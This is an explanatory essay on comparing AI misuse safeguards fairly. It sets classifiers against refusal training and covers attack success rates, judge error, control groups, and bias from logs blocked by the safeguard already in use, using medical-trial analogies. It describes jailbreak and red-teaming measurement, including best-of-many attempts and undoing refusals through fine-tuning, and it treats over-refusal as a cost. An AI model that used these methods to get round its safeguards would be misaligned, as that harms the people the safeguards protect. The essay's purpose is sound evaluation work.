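# Comparing AI safety methods fairly when one of them is already in wide use

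## What would make a comparison of two safety methods fair?

A safeguard is any measure an AI developer uses to stop its system from producing or doing something harmful. For example, a developer may train a chatbot to decline to explain how to make a weapon, and may have a second program read the conversation in case the training fails. In its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses the narrower term "misuse safeguards" for technical measures that keep users from eliciting harmful information or actions.

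Some safeguards are now widely used, and researchers keep proposing others. A developer with a working safeguard (the incumbent) and a promising new one (the challenger) can keep what it has, switch, or run both. Choosing well requires a fair comparison, and giving both methods the same test is not enough to make the comparison fair. Medicine has faced a similar problem for decades, because many new drugs arrive when doctors already have an older one to prescribe.

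Most comparisons of safeguards rely on the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that attackers achieve against a system under stated conditions. Developers measure it by red-teaming, in which they pay people or ask volunteers to make the system fail, so that they can find its weaknesses before others exploit them. Some of the attacks are often automated. A judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model, then decides which responses count as harmful. Safeguards also cause harm, which is usually measured by the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a system blocks or declines.

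### Methods around the model and methods inside it

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, describes several kinds of safeguard in its report on mitigations. Two of them are similar enough in purpose to be alternatives for the same task.

Safety classifiers work alongside the main model, flagging or blocking harmful exchanges. A classifier can be a separate model or a small detector that reads the main model's internal activity. To build its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, writes explicit rules separating permitted from restricted content, generates artificial training examples from those rules, and trains a classifier on the examples. This type of classifier can read an answer as the main model produces it and cut it off partway. Constitutional Classifiers withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming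 aimed at universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that defeat a safeguard on many different requests.

Alignment training changes the model itself. In refusal training, the simplest example, a developer collects examples of the behavior it wants, including refusals of dangerous requests, and further trains the model to imitate them. Developers usually add reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers that people or other AI systems prefer, and some now train for the safest useful answer instead of a flat refusal. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this training tends to change a model's behavior without removing its capabilities. A model that refuses a blunt request may comply with a disguised one, and further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the refusals entirely.

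Classifiers are easier to test separately than alignment training, because a developer can swap one classifier for another and run the same attacks against the same model. Alignment training can't be detached from a model in this way, so a developer needs a second version of the model that never had it to see what it contributes. Some developers keep a helpful-only model for this kind of testing, trained to be useful but not to refuse.

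### Three comparators

A new safety method can be measured against no safeguard, the method already in use, or the two methods combined. These comparisons can give very different results. Suppose attackers achieve 80% of their goals against a model with no safeguard, 10% with the existing method, 12% with the new one alone, and 3% with both.

Compared with no safeguard, the challenger cuts successful attacks by 85%. A researcher can learn from this that the idea works and roughly how well. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same unprotected baseline as a starting point for estimating how much risk remains after all the safeguards are in place. But a developer thinking of replacing the incumbent needs to compare the two methods directly. In this example, switching would make things slightly worse despite the 85% reduction, since the incumbent lets through 10% of attacks and the challenger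 12%.

Testing the two methods together shows how much each adds to the other. Adding the challenger to the incumbent cuts the share of attacks that get through from 10% to 3%. Retiring the incumbent and relying on the challenger alone would raise it to 12%. The 3% has to be measured because it can't be calculated from the 10% and the 12%. If the two methods had missed mostly the same attacks, the combined figure would have stayed near 10%, and the challenger would have added almost nothing despite performing well by itself.

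Drug trials have a counterpart for each comparator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes them in its guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001). The control group can receive a placebo, no treatment, or an established drug (an active control). In an add-on study, everyone receives the standard therapy, and half also get the new drug while the rest also get a placebo. The FDA notes that one trial can include several kinds of control group, and that this is often the most informative design.

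### When two attack success rates are comparable

Even with the right comparator, we still have to compare two numbers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when that is legitimate, starting with a drug trial. Suppose 40% of patients on the standard treatment survive three years, against 65% on a new one. The difference is a fact about those patients. But to say that the new treatment is better, a doctor has to treat both figures as estimates of survival in the whole population of such patients, which nobody has observed. This unobserved quantity is the estimand, the exact quantity a study is trying to estimate.

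An attack success rate is an estimate. The quantity it estimates, its estimand, depends on what counts as a success, which population of harmful goals the testers draw from, what resources, information and access the attackers have, and how the testers turn many attempts at one goal into a single verdict of success or failure. Chouldechova and colleagues consider a comparison of two rates meaningful when their estimands are comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate validly measures its own estimand.

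It would be unfair to compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Chouldechova and colleagues found essentially the same mistake in a well-known study of attacks. Huang and colleagues had reported that their new attack achieved 89% of its goals against a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, compared with 31% for an older attack. But for each goal, they had collected 392 responses with the new attack (eight under each of 49 settings), used a scoring model to pick the most promising, and sent only that one to the judge. With the older attack, they collected one response per goal. The 89% therefore roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 tries works, while the 31% estimates how often a single try works.

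The number of tries can affect a measured success rate more than anything else. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, that chance is 98%. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment, the success rate for single tries stayed near 20% under almost all the settings, so most of the apparent advantage came from counting the best of many tries. They also repeated undisguised requests 50 times each against a small Llama 2 model, and for 83% of the goals at least one response counted as harmful. In another study, the best of 17 purpose-built attacks had scored 88% on that model. The two studies did not use identical judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that sophistication explains little of the best attack's success.

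Those studies ranked attacks, but the same problem affects rankings of safeguards. A safeguard that fails on 1% of tries will fail on 1% of goals if testers try each goal once, and on 98% if they try each goal 392 times. If the inventors of a new method report its single-try rate, and the published results for the widely used method come from repeated tries, the new method will look almost a hundred times safer even though the two may be equally good.

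The choice of goals can also make a comparison unfair. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing systems across different categories of harm to giving one class a beginner's test and another a graduate test. If one system has a low rate on hard goals and another has a high rate on easy goals, the difference is little evidence of which system is safer.

### Whether each rate measures what it should

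A fair comparison needs the right goals as well as identical ones. Chouldechova and colleagues went through 160 "harmful" requests from a large published evaluation and found many that any reasonable system should answer, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break the OpenAI policy the test was meant to reflect. They judged seven others borderline and two plainly acceptable. A comparison on such requests would favor whichever method refuses more, because the test counts answering a harmless question as a failure.

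Judges make mistakes as well, and the size of the resulting error follows from a short formula:

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful response. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful. The first term is the share of attempts that succeed and are labeled harmful, and the second is the share that fail but are labeled harmful. Their sum is the success rate a study will report on average, and it is guaranteed to equal α only if the judge is perfect. The formula applies to single attempts and assumes that the judge's error rates are constant across a system's responses.

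Chouldechova and colleagues use it to describe two equally safe systems, each with α = 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time about each. The measured rates are still different, at 0.46 and 0.60. The error rates in the table reproduce their figures, and the last row applies the same error rates to two much safer systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
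| Judge's accuracy when α = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Measured rate when α = 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Measured rate when α = 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

For system A the sum is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46, and for B it is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60. The judge misses more real harm on A and raises more false alarms on B, but its overall accuracy doesn't show this. A reader would conclude that A is safer by 14 percentage points when there is no difference. The last row is closer to what a developer comparing two good safeguards would face. When real successes are rare, nearly everything the judge flags is a false alarm, so the measured rates mostly reflect the judge's errors.

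The choice of judge has already changed which of two real systems looked safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An AI judge put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Judging errors seem especially likely to distort comparisons between classifiers and retraining. When a classifier blocks an answer, it typically leaves a standard notice that hardly any judge will misread. A retrained model may answer partly or with warnings, which judges find hard to score.

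*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six commonly used judges on two sets of responses that people had already labeled. The first set had 400 request-response pairs. The second had 330 and left out outright refusals to make the task harder. On the first set, the best judge, JADES, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attacks as successful. StrongReject agreed 89.5% of the time and HarmBench 88.3%. On the harder set, JADES agreed 95.2% of the time and JailbreakBench 85.5%. More than a third of the responses that JailbreakBench marked as successful attacks on that set were failures according to the human labels.

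Mu compared each judge with people, not with the other judges, but the second pair of figures implies a minimum level of disagreement between two of them. On a yes-or-no question, two judges whose accuracy differs by 9.7 points must have given different answers on at least 9.7% of the responses. That is a large gap when two safeguards may differ by a few points. The ranking of the judges is less certain than the spread. The team that created JADES also created the first set, though JADES ranked first on the second set too. Mu also ran five of the six judges on the same AI model, which isolates the effect of each judge's design but departs from how their creators released them.

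*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a harsher result. The four judges it tested performed close to chance when checked against 6,642 human labels. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Mila and the Université de Montréal gathered the labels on responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. Accuracy also varied with the model being tested. On plain requests, HarmBench's judge judged 45% of one model's responses correctly and 58% of another's. In one comparison, an attack that relies on very large numbers of attempts had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards, because with enough attempts per goal, even a judge that is rarely wrong will eventually flag a harmless response as harmful.

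These results seem to conflict with Mu's, even though both include HarmBench's judge. The most likely explanation is that *Coin Flip* labeled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the easy cases. "Close to chance" therefore describes the judges' accuracy on disputed responses, not their accuracy in general. Still, two strong safeguards will both stop the obvious attacks, so disputed responses may be most of the evidence left for comparing them.

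Judge error is partly correctable. Rearranging the formula gives α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which returns 0.5 for both systems in the example. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends an equivalent correction, with the judge's error rates estimated from a sample that people have labeled. Reusing error rates from one labeled sample for every system can make a comparison less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates this with biology questions from a general knowledge test, not a safety test. One model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but two AI judges rated it 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate. Correcting with shared error rates widened the false deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The best of the methods that used human labels for each model got the direction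 right, though it overstated the lead at 13 to 15 points. A fair comparison of two safeguards therefore needs people to label responses from both, which at least doubles the labeling, the most expensive part of the work.

### What to hold equal

Even a correct difference in attack success rates settles only part of the question. The FDA gives the example of a stronger clot-dissolving drug that saves more heart attack patients and causes more strokes. It looks better than the older drug if the trial counts deaths, and it can look worse if the trial counts deaths and disabling strokes together. A comparison of safeguards should hold the following equal, or report the difference where it cannot:

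- Attackers' effort and knowledge. Both methods should face the same number of attempts per goal, with equal time, skill, pay and access, and attackers who know as much about one as about the other.
- False refusals. A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Most classifiers have an adjustable threshold, which plays the part of a drug's dose, and the simplest fair arrangement is to set both to the same false refusal rate before attacking either.
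- Computing cost, including delay for the user. Small detectors that read a model's internal activity cost much less to run than a second language model checking every exchange.
- The underlying model, because a safeguard may look strong only because the model beneath it knows little that is dangerous or already refuses most requests.
- The judge. Using the same one for both methods is the minimum, and its error rates need checking separately on each.
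- The time period. Attackers learn, so last year's score for the incumbent and this month's score for the challenger come from different contests. The FDA makes the same demand of most drug trials, where the control group should come from the same population as the treated group and go through the trial over the same period.

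## Can there still be a control group once a method is in wide use?

Comparing two methods over the same period requires a control group that goes without the widely used one. Once a method is in wide use, researchers find it hard to justify withholding it because they believe it protects people. Even if an ethics committee approves the control group, people who know the method exists may refuse to join, drop out, or get the method somewhere else.

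### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026), a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, described in February how people's refusal to give up a productivity tool had undermined a trial of it. The tool was not a safeguard, but the trial provides figures on how such refusals affect a study.

METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, who submitted more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task before starting it, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on it. The difference in average completion time between tasks with and without permission to use AI is an estimate of the effect of allowing it.

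By then, AI agents that write code had spread among these developers. A growing share said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, so METR's study was missing some of the people who expected the most from AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another didn't finish any of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

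| | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, developers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so the raw results don't establish that AI saved time. METR thinks it probably did, and that the true saving is larger than measured. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves half the time on four of them and a tenth of the time on the other six. The average saving is 26%. If the developer keeps the four tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the trial will measure 10%. Recruiting more developers with the same habit would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 26%, because the trial would still measure AI's effect only on work that developers are willing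 to do without it.

The direction of this bias seems clear, but nobody knows its size. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. It doubts the recorded times of developers who ran several agents at once, and it calls its data very weak evidence of how much the speedup has grown since early 2025.

METR is considering several new designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade more people to comply. Assigning fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which ones to submit, although the results would be less representative of their normal work. Randomizing whole developers, so that each uses AI for everything or for nothing, would also reduce this kind of selection. But the control group would have to do all their work without AI, so even more people would refuse to join, and this design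 would also make real effects harder to detect. METR also plans to use questionnaires, records of ordinary AI use and tests of agents working alone. These avoid the recruitment problem because they don't need a group of people working without AI.

### The bone marrow transplant trials

In the late 1980s, oncologists began treating breast cancer with chemotherapy at 2 to 10 times the standard dose. Doses that high destroy the bone marrow, so doctors first removed stem cells from the patient's marrow or blood and returned them afterward. Early studies reported longer survival for some women, but most of the studies were small, and the doctors may have selected patients who would have done better on any treatment.

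GAO's *Health Insurance* (1996), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the treatment spread anyway. It was a procedure, not a drug, so it didn't need FDA approval. Of the 12 health insurers the auditors interviewed, 11 considered the treatment experimental or not yet proven, but all 12 paid for it, and only one required patients to join a clinical trial. Nine mentioned actual or threatened lawsuits. A California jury had awarded $89 million to a man whose late wife's insurer had refused to cover the transplant. At least seven states had passed laws on coverage. The estimated number of breast cancer patients receiving the treatment rose from 522 in 1989 to 4,000 in 1994.

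Meanwhile, the US National Cancer Institute was trying to run randomized trials of the transplant against conventional chemotherapy. Two of its three trials were recruiting at about half the expected rate, according to GAO, and the institute had closed a fourth because too few patients enrolled. A woman who believed the transplant was her best hope had little reason to enroll, because she could get it for certain outside the trial but might be randomly assigned to chemotherapy within it. Testing Treatments, a guide to medical research for the public, reports that enrolling about 1,000 women in two trials took seven years instead of the expected three.

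GAO cites an estimate that only about 5% of breast cancer patients receiving the transplant were in the randomized trials. According to *High-dose chemotherapy with autologous hematopoietic stem-cell support for breast cancer* (1997), an analysis of a transplant registry, about 11% of women with stage 2 or 3 disease took part in national randomized trials, as did fewer than 1% of those with stage 4, in which the cancer has spread to distant organs. Mello and Brennan's *The controversy over high-dose chemotherapy with autologous bone marrow transplant* (2001) puts the number of patients treated during the 1990s at more than 41,000. Oncology NEWS International's *The breast cancer HDCT/transplant debacle* gives a lower total of some 30,000 women. If the 5% held for the whole decade, about 39,000 of the 41,000 had the transplant outside a randomized trial.

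Even such a large number of treated women couldn't make up for the missing control group, because results depended so heavily on who received the transplant. Among women in the registry with metastatic disease, 32% of those whose cancer had responded completely to ordinary chemotherapy were alive without progression three years after the transplant, compared with 7% of those whose cancer hadn't responded at all. Without comparable women who didn't have the transplant, nobody could tell what it contributed.

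By the end of the 1990s, four trials had reported no benefit over standard treatment. Two others had reported a benefit, but auditors found them fraudulent. Use of the procedure collapsed after several of the negative results came out in 1999, as the Los Angeles Times later reported.

Later analyses found slightly better results for the transplant. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *High-Dose Chemotherapy Followed by Autologous Stem Cell Transplantation as a First-Line Therapy*, combined 14 trials of 5,747 patients with high-risk cancer that had not reached distant organs. The death rate was 9% lower with the transplant, a difference just short of statistical significance (hazard ratio 0.91, confidence interval 0.82 to 1.00). Transplant patients also stayed free of cancer somewhat longer, but were more than three times as likely to die from the treatment itself. Wang and colleagues also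 cite an analysis of individual records from 6,210 patients that found a modest but statistically significant survival gain. For metastatic disease, a summary by the breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen reports no difference in overall survival across six trials with 850 women. So the transplant may have helped some women a little, but far less than people had hoped, and those hopes had led many to avoid randomization.

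GAO notes that if the transplant had been a new drug, it would have been available mostly to trial patients until its efficacy was established. An AI safeguard is more like a procedure, because a developer can usually give it to every user as soon as it is ready. The easiest time to create a control group is during that rollout, while some users are still waiting for the safeguard anyway.

### A control group that got the treatment anyway

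People can also stay in a control group and still receive the treatment. The Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian (PLCO) trial assigned more than 76,000 American men either to annual PSA tests, which look for signs of prostate cancer in the blood, or to their usual medical care. Many men in the control group received PSA tests as part of their usual care.

The researchers were slow to recognize how many men in the control group had been screened. In 2012 the National Cancer Institute said that more than half had been screened outside the trial. Shoag, Mittal and Hu (2016) challenged the accepted figures in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to OncLive, a cancer news site, an earlier count had included only men who reported a test within the past year as part of a routine exam. Counting men who gave other reasons or intervals raised the share above 80%. The trial's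 own investigators, Pinsky, Prorok and colleagues (2016), reached a similar figure in *Extended mortality results for prostate cancer screening in the PLCO trial*. They estimated that 86% of the control group had at least one PSA test during the trial, compared with 99% of the screening group. In a typical year of the screening phase, 46% of the control group and 84% of the screening group were tested.

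The trial found no significant difference in deaths from prostate cancer. The review *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era* gives the latest results as a death rate 7% lower with screening, with an interval from 19% lower to 8% higher. But the two groups' yearly testing rates differed by only 38 percentage points, compared with 100 in a perfect trial. If the benefit is proportional to that difference, a true reduction of 30% would appear in this trial as about 11%, well within the interval. This calculation is rough, but the review also cites modeling in which screening would have cut deaths by 27% to 32% if fewer men in the control group had been tested.

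Pinsky and colleagues conclude that the trial compared organized screening with opportunistic screening and found no benefit from organizing it. That result is useful, but it doesn't show whether screening is better than no screening. A developer that turns off a classifier to create a control group could similarly mistake that group for one with no protections. The model may still refuse many requests, and the company may still ban abusive accounts, so the comparison would show only what the classifier adds to those protections.

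### When withholding the incumbent is acceptable

Randomized trials pose an ethical problem for doctors, who owe each patient the best available treatment. If doctors may randomize patients only while the evidence seems perfectly balanced, hardly any trial could finish, because the first few results would tip the balance. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed a more workable standard, clinical equipoise, in *Equipoise and the ethics of clinical research* (1987). A trial meets this standard when the expert community honestly disagrees about which treatment is better. Individual doctors can have a preference, provided they recognize that informed colleagues disagree. The trial should also be able to settle the disagreement.

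The transplant trials arguably met this standard, because nearly all the experts GAO consulted thought the evidence was insufficient for firm conclusions. Most patients still avoided the control group, even though it was ethically acceptable.

For AI safeguards, equipoise depends on what is being compared. Experts might be unsure whether a new classifier is better than the one in use, but agree that either is much better than nothing. A developer could then justify randomly assigning users to one of the two classifiers, but not leaving some users without one. Wide use alone doesn't create expert agreement, as the transplant shows, though people can easily mistake one for the other.

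The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of research ethics, normally requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one. They may use a placebo if no proven treatment exists, or if there are compelling methodological reasons and going without the best treatment exposes participants to no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. The 2024 revision kept the substance of this rule.

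It is debatable how much harm is too much. Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026), in *A victim of its own progress*, argue that trials of drugs to prevent migraine should no longer use long placebo periods by default. Placebos were easy to defend when doctors had few proven options. Several drugs now target CGRP, a molecule involved in migraine, and in 2024 the American Headache Society recommended them as a first-line choice. Patients who receive a placebo in a prevention trial typically go 12 to 24 weeks without effective prevention, whereas patients in a trial of a drug that treats single attacks can often take rescue medication within two hours.

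Lev and colleagues also argue that months of uncontrolled attacks could make migraine chronic. They concede that there is limited direct evidence from placebo groups of permanent worsening, but say their objection requires only that researchers can foresee the harm. Their case seems strongest for patients with frequent attacks, for whom months of avoidable disability are a serious harm even if they later recover fully. They accept that a placebo is easier to justify for patients with fewer attacks and no history of failed treatment.

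These trials can still recruit patients partly because access to the drugs is poor. In the UK, for example, official guidance recommends one of them only after at least three other preventive medicines have failed. A patient who can't otherwise get such a drug has a reason to accept some chance of a placebo, which Lev and colleagues think strains voluntary consent. By contrast, patients had little reason to join the transplant trials because insurers paid for the treatment outside them.

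There is also a good scientific argument for placebos. In migraine prevention trials, about 21% of patients on placebo improve by at least half, and results vary widely between trials. If an established drug happens to work poorly in one trial, a useless new drug may look just as good. A placebo group would expose the problem, because patients on the established drug would do no better than those on placebo. Statisticians call a trial's ability to detect a real effect its assay sensitivity.

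Tests of safeguards need assay sensitivity too. If red-teamers are unskilled or give up early, two classifiers may both stop every attack, and the developer won't learn which is better. Running the same attacks against an unprotected model would show whether they could succeed at all.

Lev and colleagues suggest ways to keep a placebo group while limiting the harm. A trial can have three groups and keep one on placebo for only a short time, or it can move patients to an active drug when their attacks become too frequent. Patients can also switch between the drug and the placebo, or researchers can run an add-on study. Without a placebo, researchers can test whether a new drug is no worse than the best existing one, though these non-inferiority trials have their own difficulties.

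These rules assume that the people who take the risk have agreed to it. A migraine patient who consents to a possible placebo has the headaches herself. If a developer removes a safeguard that stops a model from helping with weapons, the people at risk are mostly strangers who haven't agreed to it. The harm could also be irreversible, so by the Helsinki standard even a very good methodological reason wouldn't justify removing the safeguard. Removing a crude-language filter for a small group of consenting adults would be much easier to defend.

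The recruitment problem is also different for safeguards. METR's developers didn't want to lose a tool that helped them, but users often experience a safeguard as an obstacle. A company that asked for volunteers to use a model without one would probably find plenty, including people who wanted to misuse it. The study would then overestimate the harm for users in general, whereas METR's probably underestimated the speedup. A company could avoid this bias by assigning users at random instead of asking for volunteers, but strangers would still be at risk.

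### Running a copy without its safeguard

AI developers can still create a control group by copying a model, switching off the copy's classifier and running it in a closed environment where no user sees the answers, so nobody has to agree to go without protection. They can send the same request to the protected and unprotected copies, many times if necessary, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient both treatments from the same starting point.

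For alignment training, the equivalent control is the helpful-only model. It is less exact because it may differ from the public model in ways other than refusing less. In either case, the developer has to guard the unprotected copy closely, since theft or misuse by staff could cause the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent.

A copy restores the control group for the model's outputs. It doesn't restore one for human behavior, because people choose their requests partly in response to the safeguard. Let N₁(x) be the number of times users send request x with the safeguard in place, and N₀(x) the number of times they would send it without the safeguard. Let h₁(x) and h₀(x) be the chances that the protected and unprotected models answer it harmfully. Adding up over all requests gives three different totals:

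- Harmful answers with the safeguard: Σ N₁(x) × h₁(x)
- Harmful answers from an unprotected copy given the recorded requests: Σ N₁(x) × h₀(x)
- Harmful answers if the safeguard were really removed: Σ N₀(x) × h₀(x)

A developer can measure the first total, with some error from the judge, and can estimate the second by running the copy. The third requires knowing N₀, which nobody can observe while the safeguard protects everyone. The table uses invented numbers to show how large the difference could be.

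| | Harmful requests | Share that succeed | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard in place | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Unprotected copy, same requests | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Safeguard removed, if it had discouraged most misuse | 500 | 80% | 400 |
| Safeguard removed, if most requests had been repeat attempts | 20 | 80% | 16 |

Using the copy, a developer would estimate that the safeguard prevents 70 harmful answers. If the safeguard had been discouraging many people from trying, the true number would be 390. But if the 100 recorded requests came from 20 people who each tried five times after being blocked, they might have asked only once without the safeguard, and the true number would be 6. The estimate is 70 in both cases because the copy is used only to compare how the two versions respond to a fixed set of requests. The developer therefore can't tell whether 70 is too high or too low.

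Long conversations are harder to compare because a user's later messages depend on earlier answers. If the incumbent blocked a user's second message, the record may end there or continue with a rephrased request. The unprotected copy can answer the second message, but nobody knows what the user would have asked next. A simulated user can continue the conversation, though the result then depends on how well the simulation matches real people. The copy also can't show whether someone would have acted on a harmful answer or turned to another company's model after a refusal.

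None of this matters much for a narrow question about outputs, such as which of two classifiers stops more of a fixed set of attacks. For that, the unprotected copy is a better control than most medical trials have. A developer can also get some evidence about behavior by paying participants to pursue harmless goals that resemble dangerous ones, assigning them at random to the protected or unprotected copy, and watching how they respond to refusals. But these participants face no risk of a ban or arrest, and they may be less persistent than someone with a real motive. A developer who wants to know how actual users behave has to study them. Where the possible harm is serious, the developer has to compare groups that all have some protection, for example by leaving a small share of traffic on another safeguard.

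## How does the deployed method distort the evidence about its rivals?

A developer that can't switch off its incumbent method still has plenty of evidence for judging a challenger: logs of past conversations, collections of known failures, and the policies and judges it already uses. But the incumbent helped shape nearly all of this evidence. Some of the resulting biases favor the incumbent and others favor the challenger, and one study can contain several.

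### Exchanges that the incumbent blocked

When a classifier blocks an exchange, the log records the request and the block but not the answer the user would have received. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same gap in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant, so court records can't show how well an algorithm would have decided the cases of people the judge kept in jail.

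D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from a company that made small loans. When the human loan officers had approved a loan that an AI system would have rejected, the company could check its records for whether the borrower had defaulted. When the officers had rejected a loan that the AI system would have approved, the company had no repayment record to check.

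Suppose a developer runs a challenger over a month of logged exchanges. The challenger would block 400 exchanges that the incumbent allowed, and allow 300 that the incumbent blocked. The log contains full answers for the 400, so people can label them. Say they find 120 harmful and 280 harmless. For the other 300 there are no answers to label. If h of them would have been harmful, switching to the challenger would have these effects:

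- Change in harmful answers: h − 120
- Change in harmless exchanges blocked: 280 − (300 − h) = h − 20

| Harmful exchanges among the 300 | Change in harmful answers | Change in harmless exchanges blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −120 | −20 |
| 90 | −30 | +70 |
| 300 | +180 | +280 |

The challenger is better on both counts if h is below 20 and worse on both if h is above 120. The log alone is consistent with any h from 0 to 300. If the developer considers a wrongly blocked exchange ℓ times as bad as a harmful answer, the weighted change in errors is (h − 120) + ℓ(h − 20), which has a range of width 300 × (1 + ℓ). D'Amour, explaining a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, derives the same width in general form. The width depends only on the cases that the live system rejected and the new one would accept, so labeling the 400 more carefully wouldn't narrow the range.

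Developers can easily hide this uncertainty by accident. If they treat every block as correct, they set h to 300, which favors the incumbent. If they drop the blocked exchanges from the test, which method this favors depends on what they measure. The incumbent allowed every exchange that remains, so it missed all the harmful ones and made no false refusals. The challenger can therefore only match or beat it at catching harm, and only match it or do worse on false refusals.

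Statisticians often handle missing outcomes by giving extra weight to similar cases that they did observe. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that this tends to fail here because it requires every case to have had some chance of being observed, and cases that experts find obvious have none. A classifier with a fixed threshold is an extreme example because it always blocks everything above the threshold.

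*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only by assuming that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed, and that the recorded information explains which outcomes are missing. The second assumption is much safer for a classifier than for a judge, because a developer has the text that the classifier read, while a judge may notice things that nobody writes down.

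Unlike lenders, developers can replay the 300 blocked requests through an unprotected copy of the model, or a helpful-only model if the incumbent is alignment training, and have people label the answers. If the labels show that 90 of the 300 are harmful, the middle row of the table applies, and the developer has to decide whether 30 fewer harmful answers are worth blocking 70 more harmless exchanges.

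Replay still shows only the model's answers, not how users would have reacted. For the 400 allowed exchanges, the log may include the user's next question but not what the user did offline. Randomly assigning live traffic to the two classifiers would make replay unnecessary, because both groups would contain about the same share of harmful requests and the unseen part would cancel out when the groups are compared.

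### Test sets made from the incumbent's failures

Developers collect the deployed method's failures to fix them, and often turn the collection into a test. Suppose the deployed method and a rival each fail on 1,000 of the same 10,000 harmful requests, with 400 failures in common. On a test made from the deployed method's failures, the deployed method fails 1,000 times and the rival 400 times. The rival appears to have cut failures by 60%, although both failed equally often on the original requests. A test made from the rival's failures would favor the deployed method by the same margin.

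Some of the incumbent's failures will have been bad luck, because a model can answer the same request well on one try and badly on the next. Running the incumbent again on the same test removes the bias caused by bad luck, but not the bias caused by weaknesses that only the incumbent has.

OpenAI acknowledges this kind of selection in its own tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one set of conversations built around cases that its existing models handled poorly. For another test, OpenAI used prompts from attacker models it had instructed to break earlier GPT models, and it says the lower refusal rates of two earlier models are therefore expected. In a separate announcement, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those tests also came from attacks on earlier models, the 32.5-point gap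 overstates the improvement.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point in *GPT 5.5* about factual errors. OpenAI had tested a new model on conversations where users had flagged mistakes, which he thought should give any new model a small edge.

The most thorough study of the problem predates modern chatbots. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language tests against each of 18 models. Their algorithm trained simple classifiers on that model's internal representation of the questions, removed those the classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process. Filtering against a strong model made the test harder for all the models. On one test, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering against the strongest model, none scored above 45%, while guessing would score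 about 33%.

Phang and colleagues also found that when they filtered a test against a model, that model usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. Tests that people had written to fool a particular model showed a similar pattern, though there were only a few to examine. In two rounds of one such test, most models scored near chance, and the targeted model scored markedly below it.

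Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, found the same effect in current models. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four answer options, without the question, for 11,990 items from a Ukrainian examination for judges. He then removed the items that Haiku often guessed correctly. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Haiku had scored 38.3% before the filtering, but a reader who saw only the filtered results might conclude that it was unusually bad at exploiting clues in the options.

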